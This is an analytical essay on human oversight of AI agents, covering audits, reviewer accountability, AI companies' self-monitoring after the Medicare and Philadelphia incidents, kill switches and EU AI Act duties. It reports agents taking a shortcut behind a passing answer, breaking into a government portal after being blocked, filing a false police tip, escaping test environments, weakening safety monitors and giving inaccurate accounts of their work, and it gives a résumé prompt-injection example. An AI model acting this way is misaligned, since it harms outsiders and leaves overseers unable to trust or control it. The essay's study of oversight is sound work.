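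One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory's method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent's final numbers were close enough to the expected ones to pass. But when the scientists audited its steps, they found that it had used a single fly with a lot of tracking data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed.

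The audit exposed a faulty method behind an acceptable answer, which checking the numbers alone would have missed. With other flies, the same shortcut could have produced a badly wrong result. But auditing comes too late to prevent harm and can require a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents with the names of two cities. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

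A task on how flies walk allowed a quicker check. The agent had to label when a leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Ryo, the lead researcher, looked at a graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something has gone wrong.

Ryo's graph would miss some errors. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs normally and the graph looks plausible. The case is also weak evidence about live monitoring, because the team examined its agents' work after each run rather than watching them continuously. Ryo was showing what a useful warning sign would look like and had not used it to stop an agent.

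Steering the agent meant deciding how much of the method to put in its instructions. With a short prompt, the agent had to choose more of the method itself, which made its wrong assumptions easier to see. A detailed prompt could prevent some of those mistakes, but Rachel, the project's supervisor, worried that it would "smuggle a solution" into the test. A high score would then be weak evidence of how the agent would perform for a scientist who wrote less. Steering also leaves out whatever nobody thought to mention. For example, a scientist might have thought that averaging each fly separately was too obvious to write down.

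### Independent and system-shaped judgment

Ryo could use the graph as a check because he already knew how a fly walks. If he had learned it from the agent, the graph would have shown only that the agent was consistent.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) draws on a distinction by Kevin Baum and Johann Laux. The overseer and the system are *complementary* if each forms its judgment independently, and *hybrid* if the overseer's judgment rests partly on the system's representation of the case. For example, a consultant who reads a company's accounts can judge a model's recommendation independently, but if the consultant reads only the model's summary of the accounts, the model has shaped that judgment, even if the summary isn't meant to persuade.

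For example, suppose 10 of a model's 100 reports each contain one serious mistake. A reviewer who checks the reports against the original documents and catches 80 percent of mistakes misses 2 on average. Now suppose the same reviewer, working just as carefully, checks the reports against the model's summaries of those documents, and 6 of the 10 mistakes also appear in the summaries. The reviewer can't detect those 6 and catches 80 percent of the other 4, so an average of 6.8 mistakes get through, more than three times as many.

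Using a system can also make a person's judgment less independent over time. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people relied more on systems that gave direct answers than on ones that supported deliberation. That reliance made them worse at noticing even obvious errors when the system later gave wrong guidance. Employers tend to prefer direct answers because they save time, so the decline in people's judgment may go unnoticed until the system makes a serious mistake.

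### What interface changes did for eight tutors

Faas and colleagues spent three months with eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant on a university statistics course. The assistant discussed exercises with 159 students. Each tutor reviewed at least five anonymous conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved.

The tutors found the work repetitive and did not know whether their comments made any difference. In the ninth week, the researchers gave them five new interface features and used their comments to revise the assistant's instructions.

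| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing conversations | Tutors could focus on the more interesting ones |
| Page for sharing conversations | Created a sense of community among tutors |
| Replies to tutors' comments | Welcome, but tutors wanted them more often |
| Option to save a conversation for later | Attracted little discussion; one tutor used it to get advice from colleagues |
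| Messages to students | Allowed more direct corrections, but students could not reply |
| Revised instructions for the assistant | Made the value of the work clearer, but happened only once |

Seven of the eight tutors then gave higher ratings for mastery, their sense of understanding the task and being able to do it well, and the eighth gave the same rating as before. But all except one rated their connection with other people as the same or lower, even though they liked the sharing page. Faas and colleagues suggest that the page made the tutors notice how little contact the task had involved. The tutors also remained unsure whether their comments mattered.

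It is hard to tell which changes helped, because the tutors received them all at once and used them for only about three weeks, and there was no comparison group. The study also measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. People who feel more capable don't necessarily catch more mistakes, as the overconfident programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* showed.

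Counting mistakes would have been difficult anyway, because no one had settled what the assistant was supposed to do. One tutor saw a problem in one conversation, then took the opposite view of the same thing in another. Faas and colleagues point out that nobody can measure how well an overseer detects errors without a fixed standard for what counts as an error. An interface can show tutors where they disagree, but the teaching team or the provider has to choose the standard, or the choice is left to whichever tutor opens the conversation.

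Several tutors valued what they learned from the work, including how the assistant answered questions. Faas and colleagues see a risk in designing for such learning, because tutors who learn from the assistant may come to judge it by what they learned from it.

### When explanations help

Some people argue that reviewers need more explanation from the model because they can't read everything it has done. The fruit fly case gives this view some support. If the agent had reported that it used one fly because that fly had the most data, a scientist would have spotted the problem at once. The off-switch game adds theoretical support. In that game, the user can safely make every decision if the assistant shares the user's goals and can report everything it has observed.

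Real agents may report their work incompletely or inaccurately. The fruit fly agent could just as easily have written that it had averaged all the flies. Passi and Singh warn that models' explanations of their own steps can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Training on human ratings can also reward explanations that merely sound right.

Spatola cites an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, which found that explanations reduce overreliance only under certain conditions. They help most when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and when people have a good reason to scrutinize the answer. A reviewer who has to approve 40 reports in a morning has very little reason to scrutinize each one.

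By this standard, a good explanation makes the answer quick to check. Suppose a model concludes that a supplier has overcharged a company by $400. If it cites the line on the invoice and the clause in the contract, the reviewer can compare them in a minute. Three paragraphs about how carefully it considered the supplier's prices would give the reviewer more to read, and the reviewer would still have to find both documents.

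Even good references lead the reviewer only to what the model found. If a model checking invoices reports one overcharge but misses another, the reviewer will not find the second by following the references for the first. The reviewer also needs to read some of the invoices without the model's help, preferably before seeing its conclusions.

Passi and Singh propose an interface in which users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. This would make a long record much easier to use, provided the steps come from a log of what the agent did. If the model wrote a new account of its steps instead, users would again be checking its work against evidence it had supplied.

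### What a reviewer needs before taking the blame

A reviewer's signature on a report shows who approved it. It is fair to ask that person what they checked, but they should be blamed for a mistake only if they had a reasonable chance of finding it.

To catch a model's mistakes, reviewers need the material the model worked from, a record of its actions that doesn't depend on its own account, an understanding of what counts as a mistake, and enough time to look for one. A scientist who received only the fruit fly agent's final numbers could not have known that the agent had used one fly. It would be fair to ask the scientist why they missed this if they had also had the tracking data, the agent's code, the laboratory's rule about averaging, and an hour to look.

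The reviewer must also be able to act on what they find. Passi and Singh recommend that organizations decide who may halt an agent, demand a rerun or challenge an output before anyone relies on it. They also want organizations to adopt an agent only if they get access to the relevant logs. Without those logs, reviewers have to rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

The consultant study recommends teaching employees to recognize persuasive tactics and to check facts outside the chat. Some evidence for the first comes from politics, where *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a benefit from brief training. Checking outside the chat is probably more important, because a reviewer can recognize flattery and still not know whether a sales figure is right.

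They also suggest "judge agents," models that criticize other models' output. A judge that reads the original documents could catch errors a tired reviewer would miss. But if it reads only the first model's summary, that summary shapes its judgment as much as it would a human's, and adding the judge's approval to the file could make the human reviewer look better informed than they were.

Spatola recommends testing whether people can still detect a system's failures after using it repeatedly. Such a test would also help an employer decide whom to hold accountable. If reviewers miss half of the planted errors at the pace their employer sets, it would be unfair to punish one of them for missing a real error of the same kind, since the employer knew how likely that was. It would be fairer to punish a reviewer who had the documents and enough time to check them but approved the report without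 opening them.

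## AI companies that monitor their own agents

A public agency may not know that an AI agent has misused its website, so it may not know to ask for the agent's logs. In mid-2026 this happened to the agency that runs Australia's Medicare program and to the Philadelphia police. In each case, an AI company was running the agent in a test and discovered the misuse weeks later. The agency learned of it only because the company reported it.

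In tests like these, the company oversees the agent. It also built the agent, set the task and decided what the agent could access, so it had more control over the outcome than anyone else in either case.

### The Medicare portal and the Philadelphia tip

OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public files. The non-public files included aggregate statistics and internal file names but no individual records, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister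 says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and Claude used its form to send the police a false tip from someone who claimed to have seen a suspect nearby. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Whoever wrote the instructions apparently did not anticipate that a form that looked harmless could go to a homicide unit.

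| | OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | Claude, Philadelphia police site |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 19 June | 18 July |
| Company notices | By 12 August, up to 54 days later | 28 September, 72 days later |
| Company tells the agency | 10 September, 29 days after that | 7 October, 9 days after that |
| Public learns | 24 September, from the prime minister | By 9 October, from the police and Anthropic |
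| Total time from incident to notice | 83 days | 81 days |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the delay as 84 days because it counts from 18 June, which was the US date when the breach happened.

OpenAI's security team found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The company told ITPro that it spent the next month validating and investigating the facts. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia's inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later in a daily check, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office was told nine days after the email. The government therefore accounted for a small part of the delay, but nine days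 is a long time to pass on a warning about a live weakness.

Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, quote Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the agent "didn't accept no for an answer" when the portal blocked it. Albanese complained about the delay and about OpenAI's use of a public mailbox, and promised to find out why government systems had missed the breach. OpenAI apologized for the incident and its handling of it, according to Arab48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), an Arabic-language report that draws on the Associated Press.

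The Philadelphia police website marked Claude's false tip as spam, so no detective saw it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic stopped the automated testing when it discovered the submission. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them. Anthropic also briefed the White House, because its review had found other cases involving government sites.

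The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Anthropic judged that the incidents in its report had minimal real-world impact, and that Claude seemed to be creating example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The police replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, that their own safeguards had limited the impact and that this did not make the fabrication less serious. Their reply is fair, because Anthropic had not arranged for the spam filter to catch the tip, just as OpenAI had not arranged for the Medicare portal to hold only statistics.

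### What OpenAI says it changed

In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI tightened its rules afterward, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes them as of November. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out so that it can find gaps in the barriers. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that the work is safe enough to proceed. Its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may examine these decisions.

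OpenAI now monitors more of its own work. In August, it acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its earlier monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The Medicare agent was working on an internal evaluation, so its run may have been among those not monitored. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

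Anthropic has cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations. Like OpenAI's ban on live access during frontier training, this limit is set in advance, so it protects outsiders even when nobody is monitoring the agent. It also makes the evaluations less reliable, because an agent may behave differently on a closed network than on the real websites where customers will use it.

AI models do much of the monitoring, including the automatic review of coding agents, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. According to ABC News, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. A monitored system may therefore also help maintain its own monitor.

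### What the 35 seconds leave out

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt any job using a model for research. Every job has an identification number, and the software running the model checks with Control Room before it produces output for that job. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room refuses further requests, and the output ends within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking at every step.

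This stop is much better than the one Summer Yue had for her email agent, because it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation or on each experiment's code. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains that many researchers write and frequently change that code, whereas all research jobs reach the models through a few shared routes. Output also stops if Control Room fails.

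But the 35 seconds begin only when the order arrives, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. They cover only the time to act in the timing condition, and leave out the time to notice and the time to judge. OpenAI's targets from August suggest how long those could take. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had up to 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. If both steps took the full time, the agent could run for an hour before anyone ordered a stop, and the 35 seconds would be about 1 percent of the total.

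That hour starts only after the monitoring detects something. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach, and the agent had retrieved the files on the first morning, so halting it faster after detection would have made no difference.

Deciding whether to stop an agent can also take longer than planned. In September, an OpenAI research model found a way to reach an outside chatbot from its closed test environment. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone shut it down by hand. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which led to confusion about whether it should have been stopped.

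Control Room might have fixed the automatic stop, but it can't help a hesitant reviewer decide whether to order a stop. OpenAI already had a sensible default for that decision in August, which was to pause unless staff could rule out danger within half an hour. If the September alert was in the most serious category, OpenAI did not follow that default.

CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room, or figures for how often it has halted a job and how many of those halts were false alarms. The underlying program may also keep running after the model's output stops, which could matter if the model has already started something that needs no further instructions.

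### Who monitors the monitor?

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked this question in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), a paper about why firms exist. In one of their examples, two men lift heavy cargo into a truck together. Nobody can tell from the loaded truck how hard each man worked, so either can slack off and leave the other to bear part of the loss. It may therefore be worthwhile to have someone specialize in watching the work, but that person can slack off too.

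Alchian and Demsetz's answer is to give the monitor whatever is left after paying everyone else, along with the power to hire and dismiss workers and change their terms. Suppose a crew brings in $1,000 a day when its owner, who is also the monitor, watches closely and $900 when the owner doesn't, and wages and other costs come to $800. The owner keeps $200 a day by watching closely and $100 otherwise. Carelessness costs the owner $100 a day, so nobody else has to check that the owner is paying attention.

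Now suppose the crew also does $100 of damage a day to cars parked nearby. The owner still keeps $200 unless the drivers find out who hit their cars and make the firm pay. The owner therefore has much less reason to catch a clumsy worker than a lazy one.

An AI company is in a similar position. If an agent wastes computing power or deletes the company's own files, the company bears the loss and has good reason to watch for it. When an agent enters a government portal, Services Australia has to investigate and repair the damage. On purely financial grounds, a company will pay for monitoring only if

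*share of the harm the company pays for × harm prevented > cost of monitoring*

In a hypothetical case, monitoring that costs a company $1 million and prevents $5 million of harm is clearly worth having. But the company saves money by monitoring only if it would otherwise have paid for more than 20 percent of that harm. If victims trace one incident in ten to the company and recover their full losses each time, the company would pay for 10 percent of the harm, or $500,000, which is less than the cost of monitoring.

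The share may be low in practice, since neither Services Australia nor the Philadelphia police had noticed anything. Searching old records is even harder to justify financially, because it can't prevent the original harm and may uncover something the company then has to admit.

Yet OpenAI did search billions of runs, and both companies told the agencies what they had found. Companies also care about their reputations, their customers and the rules governments may impose, and many of their employees presumably want to prevent harm. Alchian and Demsetz's argument allows for this, but it is still a reason not to rely on companies to look when the public has stopped paying attention. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach only after the Hugging Face incident had brought its agents under scrutiny.

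### What the company can do and what outsiders can check

The best argument for leaving monitoring to the company is that it has access others lack. Only OpenAI had the records of those billions of runs, and only a developer can easily inspect a model's internal activity while it works. The company can also act faster, since a regulator who had to contact it first would be far too slow to stop an agent. Its engineers also know which behavior is unusual for their own model. Governments may not have comparable experts. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people who would test models and investigate incidents were in the government's plan.

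These are good reasons for companies to do the real-time work, but much weaker reasons for letting them decide alone whether the work is good enough or when to tell the people affected about a failure. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October that notification was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a law requiring it.

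On 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI published a voluntary policy on disclosing misbehavior, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six incident reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. Holding it back was defensible, because Services Australia had confirmed the weakness only the day before and government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. But the public could not tell from the reports that a more serious case was missing.

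California has since sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations.

In November OpenAI agreed to let four research organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. In Apollo's part, the most relevant to oversight, six people will spend four months assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. They will have access to training data, monitoring systems and behavior the monitors have flagged.

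*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces Apollo's terms. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can publish the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

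Those terms are useful because readers will at least learn that evidence is missing. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees whom the company has not approved in advance.

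Internal messages would be especially useful for understanding a case like the one in September, because they might show why the run continued for two and a half hours after the alert, while a log can show that it did. Mowshowitz welcomes the program, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the assessors provide systemic oversight, which they can do well without watching agents live. But they need to be able to find problems that OpenAI's monitors missed, which requires more than a list of what those monitors flagged.

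### How Australia and the European Commission have responded

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the Medicare breach. It plans to create a regulator that can penalize companies for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. The country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

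Albanese presented mandatory reporting as settled, but the recommendation was only that the government should "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government has not said what the deadline would be.

A reporting deadline that ran from the day a company discovered an incident would help less than people angry about late notice might expect. With a three-day limit, Services Australia would have heard after 57 days instead of 83, and the Philadelphia police after 75 instead of 81. Most of the delay came before discovery, so the rules also need to require companies to look for incidents. A regulator could test whether they do by arranging for an agent to do something harmless but forbidden on a website the regulator controls, then timing how long the company takes to notice and report it.

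The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offense for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. If courts counted adequate monitoring among those steps, a company could no longer save money by not monitoring. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that companies that disclose incidents promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties. This is sensible, because otherwise the company that searches hardest would find the most incidents and pay the most in penalties. The protection should not extend to liability for the harm itself, or outsiders would still bear the losses.

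HeadTopics reported that OpenAI is not expected to face penalties over the Medicare breach. Albanese called the breach's direct implications minor, and did not answer directly when reporters asked whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that governments should first consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion.

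The government has published the review's recommendations but not the full text, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the review made clear that Australia already had really good cybersecurity protections. Outsiders cannot check his claim, and it is hard to reconcile with a breach that government systems missed.

By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, after they disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research. If they are right, the Commission could have less power over an agent while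 a company is testing it internally, when outsiders know least about it, than after its release.

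## Whom the law makes responsible for monitoring

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between two organizations. The *provider*, usually the company that develops and sells an AI system, must design the system so that people can oversee it. The *deployer*, the organization that uses the system, must assign people to oversee it. Both duties apply only to high-risk systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, education, lending and policing.

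British law makes a company, rather than the person in the driver's seat, responsible for the driving while a vehicle drives itself.

### What providers and deployers must do

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online copy of the text as of July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate," the overseers must be able to:

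- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state

Nothing in the list sets how quickly an overseer must be able to do these things.

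The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to "natural persons," meaning human beings rather than companies or software. These people must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and the deployer must support them. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor.

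The Act does not require the deployer to publish the overseer's name or choose just one person, so a team working in shifts would qualify. It sets no qualification, minimum hours of training or limit on how many systems one person may oversee. Authority presumably means that overseers can stop the system without first persuading a manager. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

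Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that deployers do not have to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. This seems too strong. Article 26 requires deployers to take appropriate measures to follow the provider's instructions. It also lets them organize their resources as they choose "for the purpose of implementing" the provider's oversight measures, which assumes that they will implement them. If the instructions require a person to read every rejection letter, an employer that lets the system send them unread breaks the rule. The criticism is stronger when the instructions are vague, because almost anything could count as "monitoring the system regularly." Providers also have a commercial reason to keep their instructions undemanding.

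Some deployers don't realize they have any duties. A consultant who helps them prepare writes in IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* that many think complying with Article 26 is the vendor's job.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force and postponed them without changing their wording. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

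### A recruitment agent, step by step

Suppose a hotel chain uses an AI agent to handle 1,200 applications for 30 receptionist jobs. The agent screens applicants, answers their messages within seconds, and calls on other companies' agents to check diplomas and book interviews.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that screens people for jobs as high-risk, however its provider describes the technology. Having a recruiter approve every decision doesn't change this. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*.

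If the chain buys an agent made for recruitment, the vendor is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The chain assigns one of its recruiters to oversee the agent.

The roles are less clear if the chain uses a general-purpose agent to handle job applications. Under Article 25, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. The chain would then have to build the stop button as well as assign someone to use it. The original developer must help by sharing documentation and known failures, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

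But the developer may have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under the draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the instructions suggest the agent would be good at sorting résumés.

When a screening agent proposes to reject 900 applicants, the recruiter is the overseer, but the Act does not clearly require her to approve each rejection. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the provider's risk assessment determines whether someone must approve an action beforehand, watch it live or review it later.

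If the recruiter has eight hours to review the 900 rejections, she can spend 32 seconds on each, or more than five minutes on each of 90 chosen at random. If the agent wrongly rejected 45 people, her sample would include four or five of them on average. That might be enough to alert her, but the other 40 or so would still be wrongly rejected unless she reopened the whole batch. Sampling works much better if the agent holds all 900 emails until she has finished.

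At 11 p.m. an applicant asks an AI agent whether a job requires fluent German. The agent wrongly answers that it does, and the applicant withdraws. The recruiter is still the assigned overseer, but she is asleep. A stop button would not have helped. The records show a withdrawal rather than a rejection, so the recruiter has no reason to look into it.

Nannini and colleagues argue that irreversible actions, such as emails to outsiders, need more than later review if they leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act does not settle whether a wrong answer about a job requirement leaves such a risk.

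AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* explains that, since August 2026, providers have had to design such agents to make clear at the start of the first interaction that the applicant is dealing with AI. From December 2027, the chain must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. Neither rule entitles an applicant to the name of a person who could correct the answer.

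An AI recruitment agent sends an applicant's diploma to another company's checking agent, which reports that the school does not exist. The recruiter sees only "education not verified." She can disregard that result, but she cannot inspect or stop the checking agent.

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools and services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Most free and open-source tools are exempt. The agreement need not name anyone to monitor the exchanges between the two agents. If the recruitment agent found the checking service by itself, there may be no agreement at all.

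The checking agent may also be high-risk if its purpose is to evaluate job applicants. A deployer would then need to assign an overseer for it. The deployer could be the hotel chain, which may not know the checking agent exists, or the company that supplied the recruitment agent. This is the largest gap in the example, because each company could reasonably believe that the other is responsible. Technical standards may not fill this gap soon. Nannini and colleagues note that a draft international standard on human oversight assumes a single system that presents separate outputs to a human reviewer.

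Data protection law also imposes duties. Nannini and colleagues summarize guidance that Spain's data protection authority published in February 2026. Under this guidance, the organization that deploys an agent and decides its purpose remains responsible for the agent's use of personal data. The authority also advises that, without human oversight, an agent should not combine three things: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data, and taking actions that affect people.

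The recruitment agent does all three. An applicant could hide a line of text in a résumé instructing the agent to email out the other applicants' files. The chain could prevent this by setting a limit in advance, such as giving the part of the system that reads résumés no means of sending email.

### Can an overseer stop and reverse an agent?

Gardhouse and colleagues object that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that people rarely have over agents. That control requires a person who can follow what the agent is doing in real time and someone who can stop it or undo its actions. Automatic shutdown requires people to specify in advance which events should trigger it, and undoing actions requires an earlier safe state to return to.

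They are right to be pessimistic about following and reversing an agent's actions, as the case of the applicant who withdrew shows, but they are too pessimistic about stopping an agent. OpenAI's Control Room shows that a provider can build a working stop button, although a person still has to know when to use it.

Nannini and colleagues add that an agent may learn to evade oversight, either from examples in its training data or because training rewarded it for doing so. They conclude that instructions are not enough and that providers need to set limits in advance. They also argue that a provider cannot currently meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems if its agent's behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace.

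### Holding only the steps that depend on approval

Approving every action takes time and money. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times article by a chief technology officer, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 percent of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. Companies facing such costs are tempted to reduce oversight to a formality.

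Nannini and colleagues propose holding only the actions that depend on an unapproved step. Suppose the recruiter has not yet approved rejecting an applicant called Ana. The agent cannot send the rejection or give Ana's interview slot to Ben, because both depend on the recruiter's decision. It can still answer Carla's question and check David's diploma. When the recruiter decides, the software checks whether the held actions still make sense before carrying them out, because Ben may have taken another job by then.

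This is a good way to keep one slow decision from stopping everything, and it removes an excuse for abandoning approvals. But it tracks the flow of data between actions, so it would miss a mistake that they share. If the agent is rejecting Ana because it misreads Portuguese diplomas, it will also misread David's while the recruiter is still deciding about Ana, because his file does not depend on hers.

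The software also needs a reliable map of which actions depend on which. If the agent creates that map itself, the recruiter again relies on evidence from the system she is supposed to check. A provider could reduce both problems by building the map outside the model and by pausing all similar decisions when an overseer questions one.

### The overseer as a "liability sponge"

Nannini and colleagues also discuss a worry raised by the legal scholar Melanie Fink, who has analyzed Article 14, that the overseer may become a "liability sponge," held responsible for failures they could not realistically have prevented. Other safeguards can then weaken even as human oversight increases, because the company can blame the person who was supposed to catch the problem. The idea resembles the moral crumple zone, but Fink worries that the law itself could create the role.

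Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the overseer personally. If the recruiter misses a wrongful rejection, the regulator would look at the hotel chain. This gives her some protection, but it also leaves her responsibilities undefined. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticized an earlier draft for giving little emphasis to what overseers are responsible for. Her employer can write a job description that makes her accountable for every decision, and then discipline her for missing one bad rejection among 900.

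Her best defense under the Act may be that deployers must give overseers the necessary support. If the chain gave her 32 seconds per applicant, it would struggle to argue that it had done so. Her defense would be stronger if regulators defined what support means.

### What makes oversight effective

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, offers practical advice rather than a legal interpretation of the Act in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The paper starts from the same four conditions for effective oversight that Ditz and colleagues adopt. It makes organizations responsible for creating these conditions by giving overseers time, training them on real failures and ensuring that nobody punishes them for an override.

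From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The advisers formally had the authority that Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires, but many of them could not use it.

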